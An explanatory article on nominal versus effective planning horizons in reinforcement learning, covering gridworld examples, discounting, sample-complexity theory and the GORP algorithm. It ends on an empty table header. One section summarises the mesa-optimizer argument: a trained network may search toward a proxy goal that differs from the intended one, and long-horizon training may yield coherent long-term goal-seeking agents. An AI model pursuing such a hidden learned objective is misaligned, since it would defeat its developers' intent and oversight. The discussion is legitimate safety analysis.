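# Nominal and effective planning horizons in reinforcement learning

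## What a planning horizon is, and why its length matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A planning horizon is how far into the future the program looks when it chooses an action. The word "horizon" can also mean the length of the task itself, and the two lengths can differ a great deal. A game may last thousands of moves, while choosing each move requires looking only a few moves ahead. This difference matters for how much training a task needs and for what kind of computation a trained network performs.

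### A gridworld of six squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the field as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks, in which an agent (the program that acts) interacts with an environment (whatever responds to its actions). The usual teaching example is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from square to square. The gridworld in this section has six squares.

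| A | B | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D (start) | E | F |

The agent starts on D and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The agent loses 1 point for every move. Reaching C gives it 10 points and ends the episode, which is one complete play-through.

A board like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the squares), a set of actions (the four moves), a rule that gives the next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The rule here is deterministic. In a stochastic version, a move might sometimes go sideways instead.

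A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The path D, E, F, C gives rewards of −1, −1 and 9, for a return of 7. This is the highest possible return because C is three moves away. The random policy picks each of the four moves with equal probability in every square. It takes 16.8 moves on average to reach C, so its expected return is 10 − 16.8 = −6.8.

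Many methods also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 the best path is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39, and a reward fifty steps away keeps only about half a percent of its value. The discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter; for γ = 0.9 it is 10. The rest of this example sets γ = 1, so delay lowers the total only through the penalty for each move.

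The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and then following a certain policy. Its values therefore depend on which policy follows:

| First move from D | Expected return if optimal play follows | Expected return if random play follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | −4.6 |
| Up | 7 | −7.0 |
| Left or down (into the wall) | 6 | −7.8 |

The greedy action is the one with the highest Q-value. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) explains that the name is used because a greedy policy looks one step ahead and relies on the Q-function for everything later. On this board an agent can be greedy with respect to the random column and still play perfectly. It moves right from D and again from E, where moving right is worth 0.2 under random play and moving up is worth −2.2. From F it moves up into C. Random play is a very poor way to reach the goal,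 but it does better from squares near the goal, so choosing the highest Q-value moves the agent toward it.

An agent that knows the rules of the board can compute optimal values by value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values, say zero everywhere, and repeatedly sets each square's value to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the next square's value. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as combining policy evaluation and policy improvement in a single update. After one sweep over the board, B and F have their correct value of 9. After the second, A and E have their correct value of 8. The third gives D its value of 7, and further sweeps change nothing. Information about the goal travels backwards one square per sweep, so each sweep looks one step further ahead. On the Pac-Man board in DTU's course page *Week 9*, the method takes about 20 updates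 to converge.

An agent that doesn't know the rules can estimate Q-values from rollouts. In lecture slides for a University of Wisconsin–Madison course, Josiah Hanna defines a rollout as following a policy until termination. To estimate the Q-value of moving right from D, the agent makes that move, then moves at random until it reaches C, and records the return. A single return is very noisy, but the average approaches −4.6 as the number of rollouts grows.

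Larger tasks have too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-function and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a network that outputs the probability of each action. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, limiting each update to a small change.

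### Four quantities behind one phrase

"Long horizon" can mean that an episode has many steps, that finding a good policy takes a lot of experience, that choosing one action well requires deep lookahead, or that a trained policy does a lot of computation each time it acts. People often treat one of these as if it implied another, usually starting from the number of steps because it is the easiest to count.

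Theorists often fix the number of steps in advance and call it the nominal horizon, T. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires. The survey distinguishes this from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether a system retains information between sessions, because a task can have many steps and still fit a short context if the software around the model summarizes as it goes.

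An agent may also take far more steps than a task requires. The six-square board requires three moves, but the random policy takes nearly seventeen. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore defines an "intrinsic horizon" as the minimum number of effective actions under an optimal policy. In its example, an agent spends 50 actions failing repeatedly at one simple sub-task, which is still short by this measure. The paper counts nested sub-goals and conditional branches separately, as "compositional depth". In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), one recorded run contains 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A task can also be long in tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a small business, exceed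 20 million tokens, though the decisions are simple. Human completion time, another common measure of length, measures how demanding a task is.

A task's sample complexity is the amount of experience needed to find a good policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define it as the smallest number of environment steps after which a learning algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. It depends on both the task and the algorithm, and it can differ enormously between two tasks with the same number of steps. *h1* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which an answer is correct only if every step in a chain is correct. If each step succeeds half the time, a chain of 20 succeeds about once in a million attempts, so an algorithm rewarded only for the final answer almost never receives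 a reward. A curriculum starts with one-step problems and adds a step whenever the learner has mastered the previous ones. Under the model's assumptions, the experience it needs grows polynomially with the length of the chain, while training on final answers alone needs exponentially more. Rewarding each step separately has the same effect as the curriculum, and the full chain is the same length in all three cases.

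In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) consider the theory of exploration essentially complete for problems with a single decision per round, at least for the worst-case questions they ask. They place problems with many steps at the current frontier. They study how many interactions a problem requires, and mostly leave aside how much computation a reinforcement learning algorithm must do with the data.

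Lookahead depth is the number of moves ahead an agent searches when choosing one action. An agent on D that tries every sequence of three moves compares 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, three of which reach the goal. At ten moves, there are more than a million sequences. Hanna states that deeper search usually leads to a better choice but takes more computation. The depth an agent needs depends on how it judges what happens after the moves it searches. If it ignores the rest of the episode, it must search three moves ahead here, because all sequences of one or two moves earn the same reward. If it judges the rest by averaging enough random rollouts, searching one move ahead is enough. Laidlaw and colleagues based the effective horizon, their measure of difficulty, on this second method.

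Trained policies that behave identically can perform different computations when they act. A policy for the six-square board can be a list with one move per square, which the agent looks up. Another program could store a map and search it for a route before every move. Both take the same three steps and earn the same 7 points, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the board. A policy also does not have to repeat the search that was used to find it. Value iteration looks three steps ahead to fill in the list, but afterwards the agent needs only the list to choose its moves.

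The number of steps in a task does not determine how much computation each action needs. Crossing a corridor of a thousand squares from end to end takes 999 moves, but an agent can follow the rule "go right" the whole way without any search. A program that receives a drawing of a large maze and must output the whole path in one answer makes only one decision, but it may have to search extensively to make it.

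### The claim that some tasks favour internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is largely responsible for making whether trained networks search when they act a question for AI safety. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. The paper calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

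The safety concern is that training selects a network by its behaviour and does not set the objective that the network's search uses. In one toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

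Hubinger and colleagues do not expect every task to produce networks that search internally. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network does not need to learn a search for it. In chess, Go and shogi, however, the best programs of the time combined learned judgement with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a plain DQN agent could learn to play chess well within reasonable limits on computation, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

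Their main reason has to do with variety. Reaching a given standard of performance takes a minimum amount of what they call optimization power, which they measure in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training can supply those bits in advance, by tuning habits into the network, or the network can supply them on the spot, by searching. Suppose an environment has N different situations, each of which demands a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) of them to build a network able to perform x bits of optimization whenever it acts, and training must spread the remainder over all N situations. The total that reaches any one situation is then

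(P − f(x))/N + x.

One more bit of internal search adds 1 to this sum and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the amount of the budget P that the bit uses. If f′(x) rises with x, search is worth adding until f′(x) = N, provided the budget is large enough. In this model, more varied environments therefore justify more search. The formula does not include the number of steps in an episode, but a longer task increases N if it involves more situations that call for different behaviour, as in a game that branches at every move.

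Length matters more directly in their argument from compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a search procedure can be a compact way of encoding a complicated policy. They describe a task with only one maze, in which the network must output a path through it. To store the path, the network must encode every turn, so a path through a thousand junctions with two exits each takes a thousand bits. A general procedure for solving mazes has a fairly short description, which stays the same length however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

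They also consider memory. A network that must finish its computation before each output has little room for an elaborate search. A network that can carry intermediate results from step to step, such as a recurrent one, can spread a search over the many steps of a long episode. Other factors in their account favour tuned habits over search. Developers often spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, and training may penalise the time a network takes to act. Training also proceeds by small improvements, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place.

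Hubinger later tied the worry explicitly to long tasks in the 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The threat that most concerns Hubinger there is reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons, such as running a company. Hubinger argues that doing well at these tasks requires acting as a coherent agent that optimizes for long-term goals, so enough training of this kind is likely to create such agents. In early 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20 to 25 percent. When the essay came out, Hubinger thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to encounter the problem but were clearly moving towards it.

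The essay infers what kind of agent can do a task from the task's length. But on the six-square board, an agent could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and using random play to evaluate the resulting positions. Similarly, a task that lasts thousands of steps might conceivably need only a few steps of lookahead at each one, so a task's length may not determine how much search it requires.

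## Theory: what a longer horizon costs in data and in planning depth

Discounting gives the simplest reason for an agent to look less far ahead than its task lasts. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent counts only the first n steps. The next reward would have carried a weight of γ^n, the one after it γ^(n+1), and so on, so everything the agent ignores is worth at most

γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + … = γ^n/(1 − γ).

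With γ = 0.99, the discount horizon is 100 steps, and the highest possible return is also 100.

| Steps the agent counts | Most that the ignored rewards can be worth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6 |
| 459 | just under 1 |
| 688 | just under 0.1 |
| 917 | just under 0.01 |

An agent that stops at the discount horizon can therefore miss more than a third of the maximum return. Beyond that point, each tenfold reduction in the error takes about 229 more steps. These figures don't depend on the nominal horizon T, so they are the same for a task of ten thousand steps and a task of ten million.

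### Searching with a simulator

Looking hundreds of steps ahead requires a lot of computation if the agent has to try out the possibilities. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much is needed when the agent has only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. Their planner calls the simulator C times for each of the A actions in the current state, then repeats this from every state returned until the tree is k levels deep. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up, averaging the C outcomes of each action and keeping the value of the best action. It takes the best action at the top of the tree and builds a new tree from the next state.

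Planning with A actions, C samples per action and a lookahead of k steps takes on the order of (AC)^k simulator calls. C and k depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states, which may be infinite. The planner needs only the average value of the next state, which C samples can estimate well even when they estimate the distribution over next states poorly.

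The running time, however, is exponential in the depth of the tree, and the depth grows with the discount horizon. With γ = 0.99, two actions and a permitted loss of 1 point out of 100, the formulas in the theorem give a depth of about 1,500 and a C of about 2 × 10^18. The number of simulator calls needed to choose one action then has about 28,000 digits. Kearns and colleagues describe a scheme that samples less at deeper levels and reduces the running time to its square root, but that number still has about 14,000 digits.

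The tree is so deep partly because the planner makes a new choice in every state, and small errors add up. Kearns and colleagues show that if each chosen action falls short of the best one by at most β, the total loss can reach β/(1 − γ), which is 100β when γ = 0.99. Even with exact lookahead, an agent that replans at every step must look 917 steps ahead, rather than 459, to guarantee a total loss below 1.

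They also proved that no planner can avoid computation that grows exponentially with the horizon if it has only a simulator and must handle every possible task. Their example is a binary tree in which one randomly chosen leaf carries a reward and nothing along the way indicates which one. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of half a point, the tree can have 68 levels and about 3 × 10^20 leaves, and the planner has to search a constant fraction of them. A policy that already contains the route needs to store only 68 turns and does no searching. The lower bound applies only to agents that begin each decision with nothing but the simulator, which excludes trained networks.

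Kearns and colleagues note that the planner can also use prior knowledge by replacing the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimated values, and that the guarantee then depends on the largest error in those estimates. If no estimate is off by more than 2 points, exact lookahead needs 69 steps instead of 459 to bring the error in the value at the top below 1.

The estimates can be much cruder than that if they rank states in the right order. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1, and compensate by adding (1 − λ)γ times the estimated value of the next state to each reward. Their toy example is a row of ten squares with a small reward to the left of the start and better rewards to the right, behind a penalty. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the discount horizon drops from 10 steps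 to 1.8, and an agent without value estimates acts short-sightedly. An agent given the values of a random policy behaved optimally at the same short horizon. The values of the short-sighted policy did not help, although that policy earns more from the starting square than the random policy does. The random policy's values rise in the same direction as the optimal ones, as they also do on the six-square board.

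### Inaccurate models

Planning further ahead can produce a worse policy when an agent has learned its model of the environment from limited data. With an exact simulator, a longer horizon can only help, apart from the extra computation it requires. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors to show this. The task's discount factor, γ_eval, determines a policy's true value, but the agent may choose a smaller one, γ, for planning only.

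In their setting the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and estimates the transitions from N samples of every action in every state. It computes the best policy for this estimated model and follows it in the real environment. With S states and A actions, the loss compared with the optimal policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SA|Π_γ|/δ)/(2N)).

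The fraction on the left is the loss from planning with a γ below γ_eval, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The rest is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data, so with little data the sum can be lowest at a γ well below γ_eval.

Π_γ is the set of policies that could be optimal for the given rewards under some transition rule. At γ = 0 it normally contains a single policy, which takes the largest immediate reward in every state. Jiang and colleagues proved that raising γ never removes a policy from the set, and that near γ = 1 it contains at least A^(S−2) policies. For ten states (S) and two actions (A), that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. They compare this to overfitting in ordinary machine learning. The more policies an agent chooses among, the more likely one of them looks best only because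 of errors in the model.

They tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and two actions, setting γ_eval to 0.99. For each task they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps. Planning with a γ below 0.99 could reduce the loss, and the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data.

The effect is better established than the bound. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the experimental result and also evaluated the bound for the same kind of task. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 below about 50,000 samples and at the full γ_eval above about 900,000. It is lowest at an intermediate value only between those sample sizes, whereas in the experiments an intermediate value helped with a few dozen short runs.

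Arumugam and colleagues also found that the set of candidate policies grows gradually with γ in such tasks, so γ can be used to control the size of that set. When they made the agent plan on the assumption that it would sometimes act at random, some randomness helped, and the best amount fell as the model improved, much as the best γ rose. Shortening the horizon seems to help because it restricts the set of plans, and other restrictions can help in the same way.

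Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, give a more direct explanation, which is that model errors accumulate along a planned path. They studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned about their transitions. As its model improves from task to task, it can plan further ahead. A single agent may also need different planning depths in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that sets the planning horizon for each state according to how much model error builds up around it.

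The structure of a task also limits how much an agent can lose by planning shallowly. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied this with accurate models. One of their measures is how much the choice of action can change the next-state probabilities. If it cannot change them at all, the agent loses nothing by taking the largest immediate reward. Another measure is the difference in value between the best and worst states. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended these measures to agents that cannot see the full state. Such an agent averages over states that look the same to it, so differences between their values tend to shrink. Their results suggest that a short horizon is especially likely to help these agents.

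### The Blackwell discount factor

An agent with an exact model and unlimited computation could plan with γ arbitrarily close to 1, but beyond some point raising γ further would not change its behavior. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives the classical result that, in a finite task, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor, which they define as the threshold above which any policy optimal for one γ remains optimal for every γ closer to 1.

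*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a task in which an agent can either stay where it is and receive a reward of r per step forever, or walk D steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The discounted return is r/(1 − γ) for staying and γ^D/(1 − γ) for walking, so walking is better once γ exceeds the threshold r^(1/D).

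| Reward per step for staying (r) | Length of the walk (D) | Blackwell discount factor | Discount horizon at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.933 | 15 steps |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.993 | 145 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.955 | 22 steps |

No fixed γ below 1 is safe for every task, because a long enough walk will make the agent stay put when it should go. The γ an agent needs depends on the strength of the temptation as well as the distance to the goal. In the last row, the agent needs a discount horizon of only 22 steps to choose a walk of 100, because the temptation is so weak that the goal's reward outweighs it even after discounting to a hundredth of its size.

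The discount horizon at the Blackwell factor only loosely resembles the effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues, though Lefebvre and Durand write that the resemblance is close. On the six-square board, any γ above zero makes the shortest paths optimal, so the Blackwell factor is zero. Yet an agent that ignores everything beyond its search must look three moves ahead from D. Discounting shrinks the goal's reward but keeps it in the calculation, while cutting the search off before the goal removes it. The Blackwell factor measures how patient an agent must be when it already has exact values for the entire future, and getting those values may take a lot of search.

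### The conjecture that longer tasks need more data

Theorists have also asked how much experience a learner needs as T grows. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that people considered long horizons very challenging, even though the amount of data in the best guarantees of the time depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty.

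Limiting the reward at each step to 1/T was thought to be the main reason that earlier guarantees hid some of the effect of the horizon T. This limit keeps the total reward at most 1, but it rules out tasks with a single large payoff. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that some of the leading guarantees gain a factor of T² under this weaker assumption. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow polynomially with T, even when the numbers of states and actions stay fixed.

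The conjecture concerns tabular tasks, in which the learner can keep separate statistics for each action in each state. Each episode lasts T steps, and its rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, but they are the same at every step. It must find, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the cube of log T. As Li and colleagues explain, the proof places a fine grid over all possible tasks and collects an optimal policy for each grid point, so at least one policy is nearly optimal for the real task. The learner evaluates all the policies, reusing the data from one to judge others. The number of episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. The grid must become finer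 as T grows, so the number of policies grows polynomially with T, and its logarithm grows only with log T. The algorithm is computationally inefficient, but an efficient one with a similar guarantee soon followed.

Li and colleagues showed that, with the number of states S, the number of actions A and the accuracy fixed, a constant number of episodes is enough for any T. Wang and colleagues had suspected that some dependence on log T was unavoidable. Li and colleagues' bound is exponential in S, and their learner gathers data by trying all A^S policies that assign one fixed action to each state. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) removed both the exponential bound and the need to try all these policies. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the leading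 term of the regret bound to that of a contextual bandit, a problem with only one decision per episode.

The table omits constants and all logarithmic factors except those in T. The last column assumes ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, and replaces the exponent O(S) with S.

| Result | Episodes needed | Grows with T? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | polynomial in S, A and 1/ε, times log³T | Slowly | – |
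| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | No | 10^18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | S⁹A³/ε² | No | 8 × 10^11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | No | 8 × 10^9 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | SA/ε² | No | 2,000 |

Even the newest bound is millions of times the lower bound in this small example. Its S⁸A³/ε term dominates until ε falls to about one in 40 million. These theorems establish how the amount of data a learner needs scales with T, but they do not give practical estimates of that amount.

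The remaining dependence on T was hard to remove because the best action can depend on how much time is left. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent can, at each step, either stay and earn 1/T or leave for a reward of 1 and earn nothing afterwards. It should stay until the last step and then leave, for a total of 2 − 1/T, but a rule that always takes the same action earns only 1. A learner may therefore need accurate values for T different amounts of remaining time.

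Zhou and colleagues get around this by using the fact that a state's value never rises as time runs out. If one rounds each value down to a multiple of 0.1, a table of ten values can change at most 100 times, so it can take at most 101 different forms, whether the episode lasts a thousand steps or a billion. The actual algorithm rounds more carefully, because this simple rounding can add variance.

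These results all measure data in episodes. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of observations at least proportional to T, so the number of environment steps required still grows with the length of the task. The results also depend on the transitions staying the same throughout an episode. If the transitions can differ at every step, the learner has T times as much to learn, and the number of episodes needed grows with T again.

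For practical tasks, the restriction to a fixed number of states probably matters more, since longer tasks usually involve new situations. The 68-level tree of Kearns and colleagues has about 6 × 10^20 states, so a bound polynomial in S is too large to be useful there, even though it does not contain T.

The learners in these proofs also explore strategically. In the early episodes of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, the learner first tries to reach a chosen state, then spends the rest of the episode collecting samples of a chosen action there. The theorems do not cover a learner that acts at random, which may need on the order of A^T episodes to hit the one rewarded sequence in a combination lock.

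They also do not limit how much a finished policy must compute when it acts. A tabular learner can look up a stored action for each state and number of remaining steps, while Kearns and colleagues' planner searches a very large tree before every move, and both can be nearly optimal on the same task.

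## The effective horizon: short lookahead judged by random play

The planner of Kearns and colleagues ignores everything beyond its search tree, so the tree has to be very deep. An agent can instead use random rollouts to evaluate the states at the bottom of the tree. Laidlaw and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and defined the effective horizon from the number of samples it needs.

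The original effective horizon theory covers deterministic tasks with a fixed starting state, T steps per episode and A actions at every step, so a solution can be a list of T actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to tasks with random events.

### GORP, line by line

The algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), has two settings, the lookahead depth k and the rollout count m. It builds its list of actions one action at a time.

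1. Start with an empty list, and carry out lines 2 to 5 for each time step i from 1 to T.
2. Go through every possible sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
3. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each one, replay the i − 1 actions already on the list, take the k actions of the sequence, then act at random until the episode ends.
4. Add up the reward from step i onwards in each episode and average the m totals. This average is the sequence's score.
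5. Find the sequence with the highest score and add its first action to the list.
6. After time step T, return the list.

Line 5 keeps only one action, even if k is large, and GORP then searches again from the next time step. Line 3 starts every episode from the beginning because a learner usually cannot jump to a state in the middle of a task. Replaying the list always leads back to the same state because the task is deterministic, so GORP only needs to be able to restart, while the planner of Kearns and colleagues needs a simulator that can start from any state.

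GORP makes T decisions. For each one it scores A^k sequences with m episodes of T steps, so the total number of environment steps is

T × A^k × m × T = T²A^(k + log_A(m)).

A learner could also ignore the structure of the task, shuffle all A^T full-length sequences, try half of them and keep the best. This has at least an even chance of finding an optimal sequence, and it takes T⌈A^T/2⌉ steps (the brackets mean rounding up). Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some task requires at least T(⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps, so no algorithm can guarantee noticeably fewer steps on every task. Their proof uses a combination lock built like the one-reward tree of Kearns and colleagues, so each failed episode rules out only one sequence.

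In the worst case, the exponent of A is the nominal horizon T. For GORP, it is k + log_A(m), and the effective horizon H is the smallest value of this exponent at which GORP solves the task.

### Earlier rollout methods

Programs for board games used rollouts long before deep reinforcement learning. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) applied them to backgammon. For each legal move, the program played the rest of the game many times, using a fixed "base player" for both sides, and then chose the move with the best average result. This is GORP's rule with k = 1, except that the base player could be any policy and the dice made the game random.

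They graded the choices on about 800 test positions, measuring how many points an average move gave away compared with the best one.

| Base player | Loss per move without rollouts | Loss per move with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Small network, weak intermediate level | 0.040 | 0.012 |

Rollouts of random play removed more than half of the random player's losses, but the result was still far worse than the small network playing without rollouts. More rollouts would probably not have made up the difference, since Tesauro and Galperin expected them to help only modestly. One step of lookahead judged by random play therefore seems well short of optimal in backgammon. With the small network as base player, the same procedure played about as well as TD-Gammon, a strong program trained by self-play, when TD-Gammon also looked only one step ahead.

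The computing time for this method grows as N × B × D, where N is the number of rollouts, B the number of legal moves and D the number of steps to the end of the game. An exhaustive search to the same depth takes time proportional to B^D. Rollouts can therefore reach the end of a long game in time that grows only linearly with its length.

This works at all because acting greedily on a policy's Q-values never does worse than following the policy itself. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) proves this classical result in a few lines. If an agent takes the greedy action once and then returns to its old policy, it does at least as well as before, by the definition of the Q-function. If it takes the greedy action twice before returning, it does at least as well as with one, and the argument continues for any number of steps.

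The improved policy may still be far from optimal. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an example with a single state and γ = 0.9. The agent can idle for 0, work for 9, or collect 10 and end the episode. Working forever is worth 90. If the old policy always idles, however, working looks worth only 9, because the calculation assumes idling afterwards, so the greedy agent takes the 10. A second step of lookahead corrects the mistake, since working once and then collecting the 10 is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Starting from the random policy also corrects it, because a random agent sometimes works again later, which raises the value of working now to at least 17. Although the random policy earns little, it tries every action, so its values include rewards that a policy fixed on one bad action would miss.

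Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, uses Newton's method to explain the size of the improvement. This method solves a difficult equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solving the simpler equation and repeating. The difficult equation here is the Bellman equation, which the optimal values satisfy and which value iteration solves gradually. Fixing the action that currently looks best in each state removes the equation's maximum over actions and leaves a linear equation, whose solution is the true value of the greedy policy. One greedy step is therefore one Newton step, which can bring the estimated values much closer to the optimal ones.

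*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that in deeper lookahead, only the final greedy choice is a Newton step, and the additional levels of search are ordinary value iteration. With enough rollouts, GORP at depth k thus performs k − 1 rounds of value iteration on the random policy's values, followed by one Newton step. GORP does this for a learner that does not know the rules of the task, whereas Bertsekas mainly considers planning from a known model.

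### k-QVI-solvability and the definition of H

To find out which tasks GORP can solve, it helps to imagine unlimited rollouts, so that every score is exact. Let Q¹ be the Q-function of the random policy. One round of Q-value iteration (QVI) turns each function into the next:

Qⁱ⁺¹(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Qⁱ(s′, a′),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. The value Q^k(s, a) is then the exact score of the best k-action sequence that begins with a. Laidlaw and colleagues call a task k-QVI-solvable if every policy that acts greedily on Q^k is optimal.

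In a 1-QVI-solvable task, the action with the highest value under random play is always optimal, so no value iteration is needed. The six-square board is 1-QVI-solvable. Every deterministic task is T-QVI-solvable, because a search to depth T covers the whole episode. Laidlaw and colleagues use a deceptive reward to prove that some tasks need the full depth, but about two-thirds of the benchmark tasks they measured are 1-QVI-solvable.

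Real rollouts are noisy, so the definition of H also includes their number. For each depth k, let m_k be the smallest rollout count that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal list. If no number of rollouts is enough, m_k is infinite. Then

H_k = k + log_A(m_k), and H = min over k of H_k.

With the best k and m, GORP's sample complexity is exactly T²A^H, not counting the samples needed to find those values. H is at least 1, and it is at most T because setting k = T and m = 1 tries every complete action sequence.

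### A worked example with three actions and ten steps

Suppose a task has A = 3 and T = 10, and exactly one action is correct at each step, but the learner does not know which. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible action sequences, and trying half of them would take 295,250 environment steps. How difficult the task is for GORP depends on how the task gives rewards.

Under partial credit, each correct action earns 1 until the first mistake, which earns 0, as does every action after it. GORP can use k = 1 and m = 1. At the first step it tries each of the three actions once, playing randomly after each. The correct action returns at least 1 whatever the random play does, and a wrong action always returns 0, so one rollout per action identifies the correct one with certainty. The same is true at every later step. H is therefore 1 + log₃(1) = 1, and GORP needs 10² × 3 = 300 steps.

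Suppose the rules stay the same, but all the points are awarded at the end of the episode. GORP still needs only 300 steps, because each rollout continues to the final step and its total includes the delayed points. That total now also includes points from earlier correct actions, but these raise the scores of all three candidate actions equally and do not affect the choice.

A combination lock gives a reward of 1 for the complete correct sequence and nothing otherwise. GORP can solve it with k = 10 and m = 1, which takes 10² × 3¹⁰ = 5,904,900 steps. This is twenty times as many steps as trying half the sequences at random, because GORP repeats its search at every time step and discards the earlier results. Since GORP has to succeed only half the time, settings that take somewhat fewer steps, such as k = 9 and m = 2, also qualify, so H is a little below 10.

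Delay hurts a learner much more if it ignores rewards beyond its search. For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective planning window, W, like k-QVI-solvability, except that value iteration starts from the immediate reward instead of the random policy's Q-function. W is the smallest depth at which acting greedily on the result is always optimal, and the corresponding learning algorithm takes T²A^W steps.

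If the task gives partial credit immediately, W is 1, because only the correct action earns an immediate reward. If it gives credit only at the end, no sequence of nine or fewer actions from the first move earns a reward. W is then 10, the length of the task, and the number of steps required rises from 300 to 5.9 million.

| Task and settings | k | m | k + log₃(m) | Steps for GORP | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
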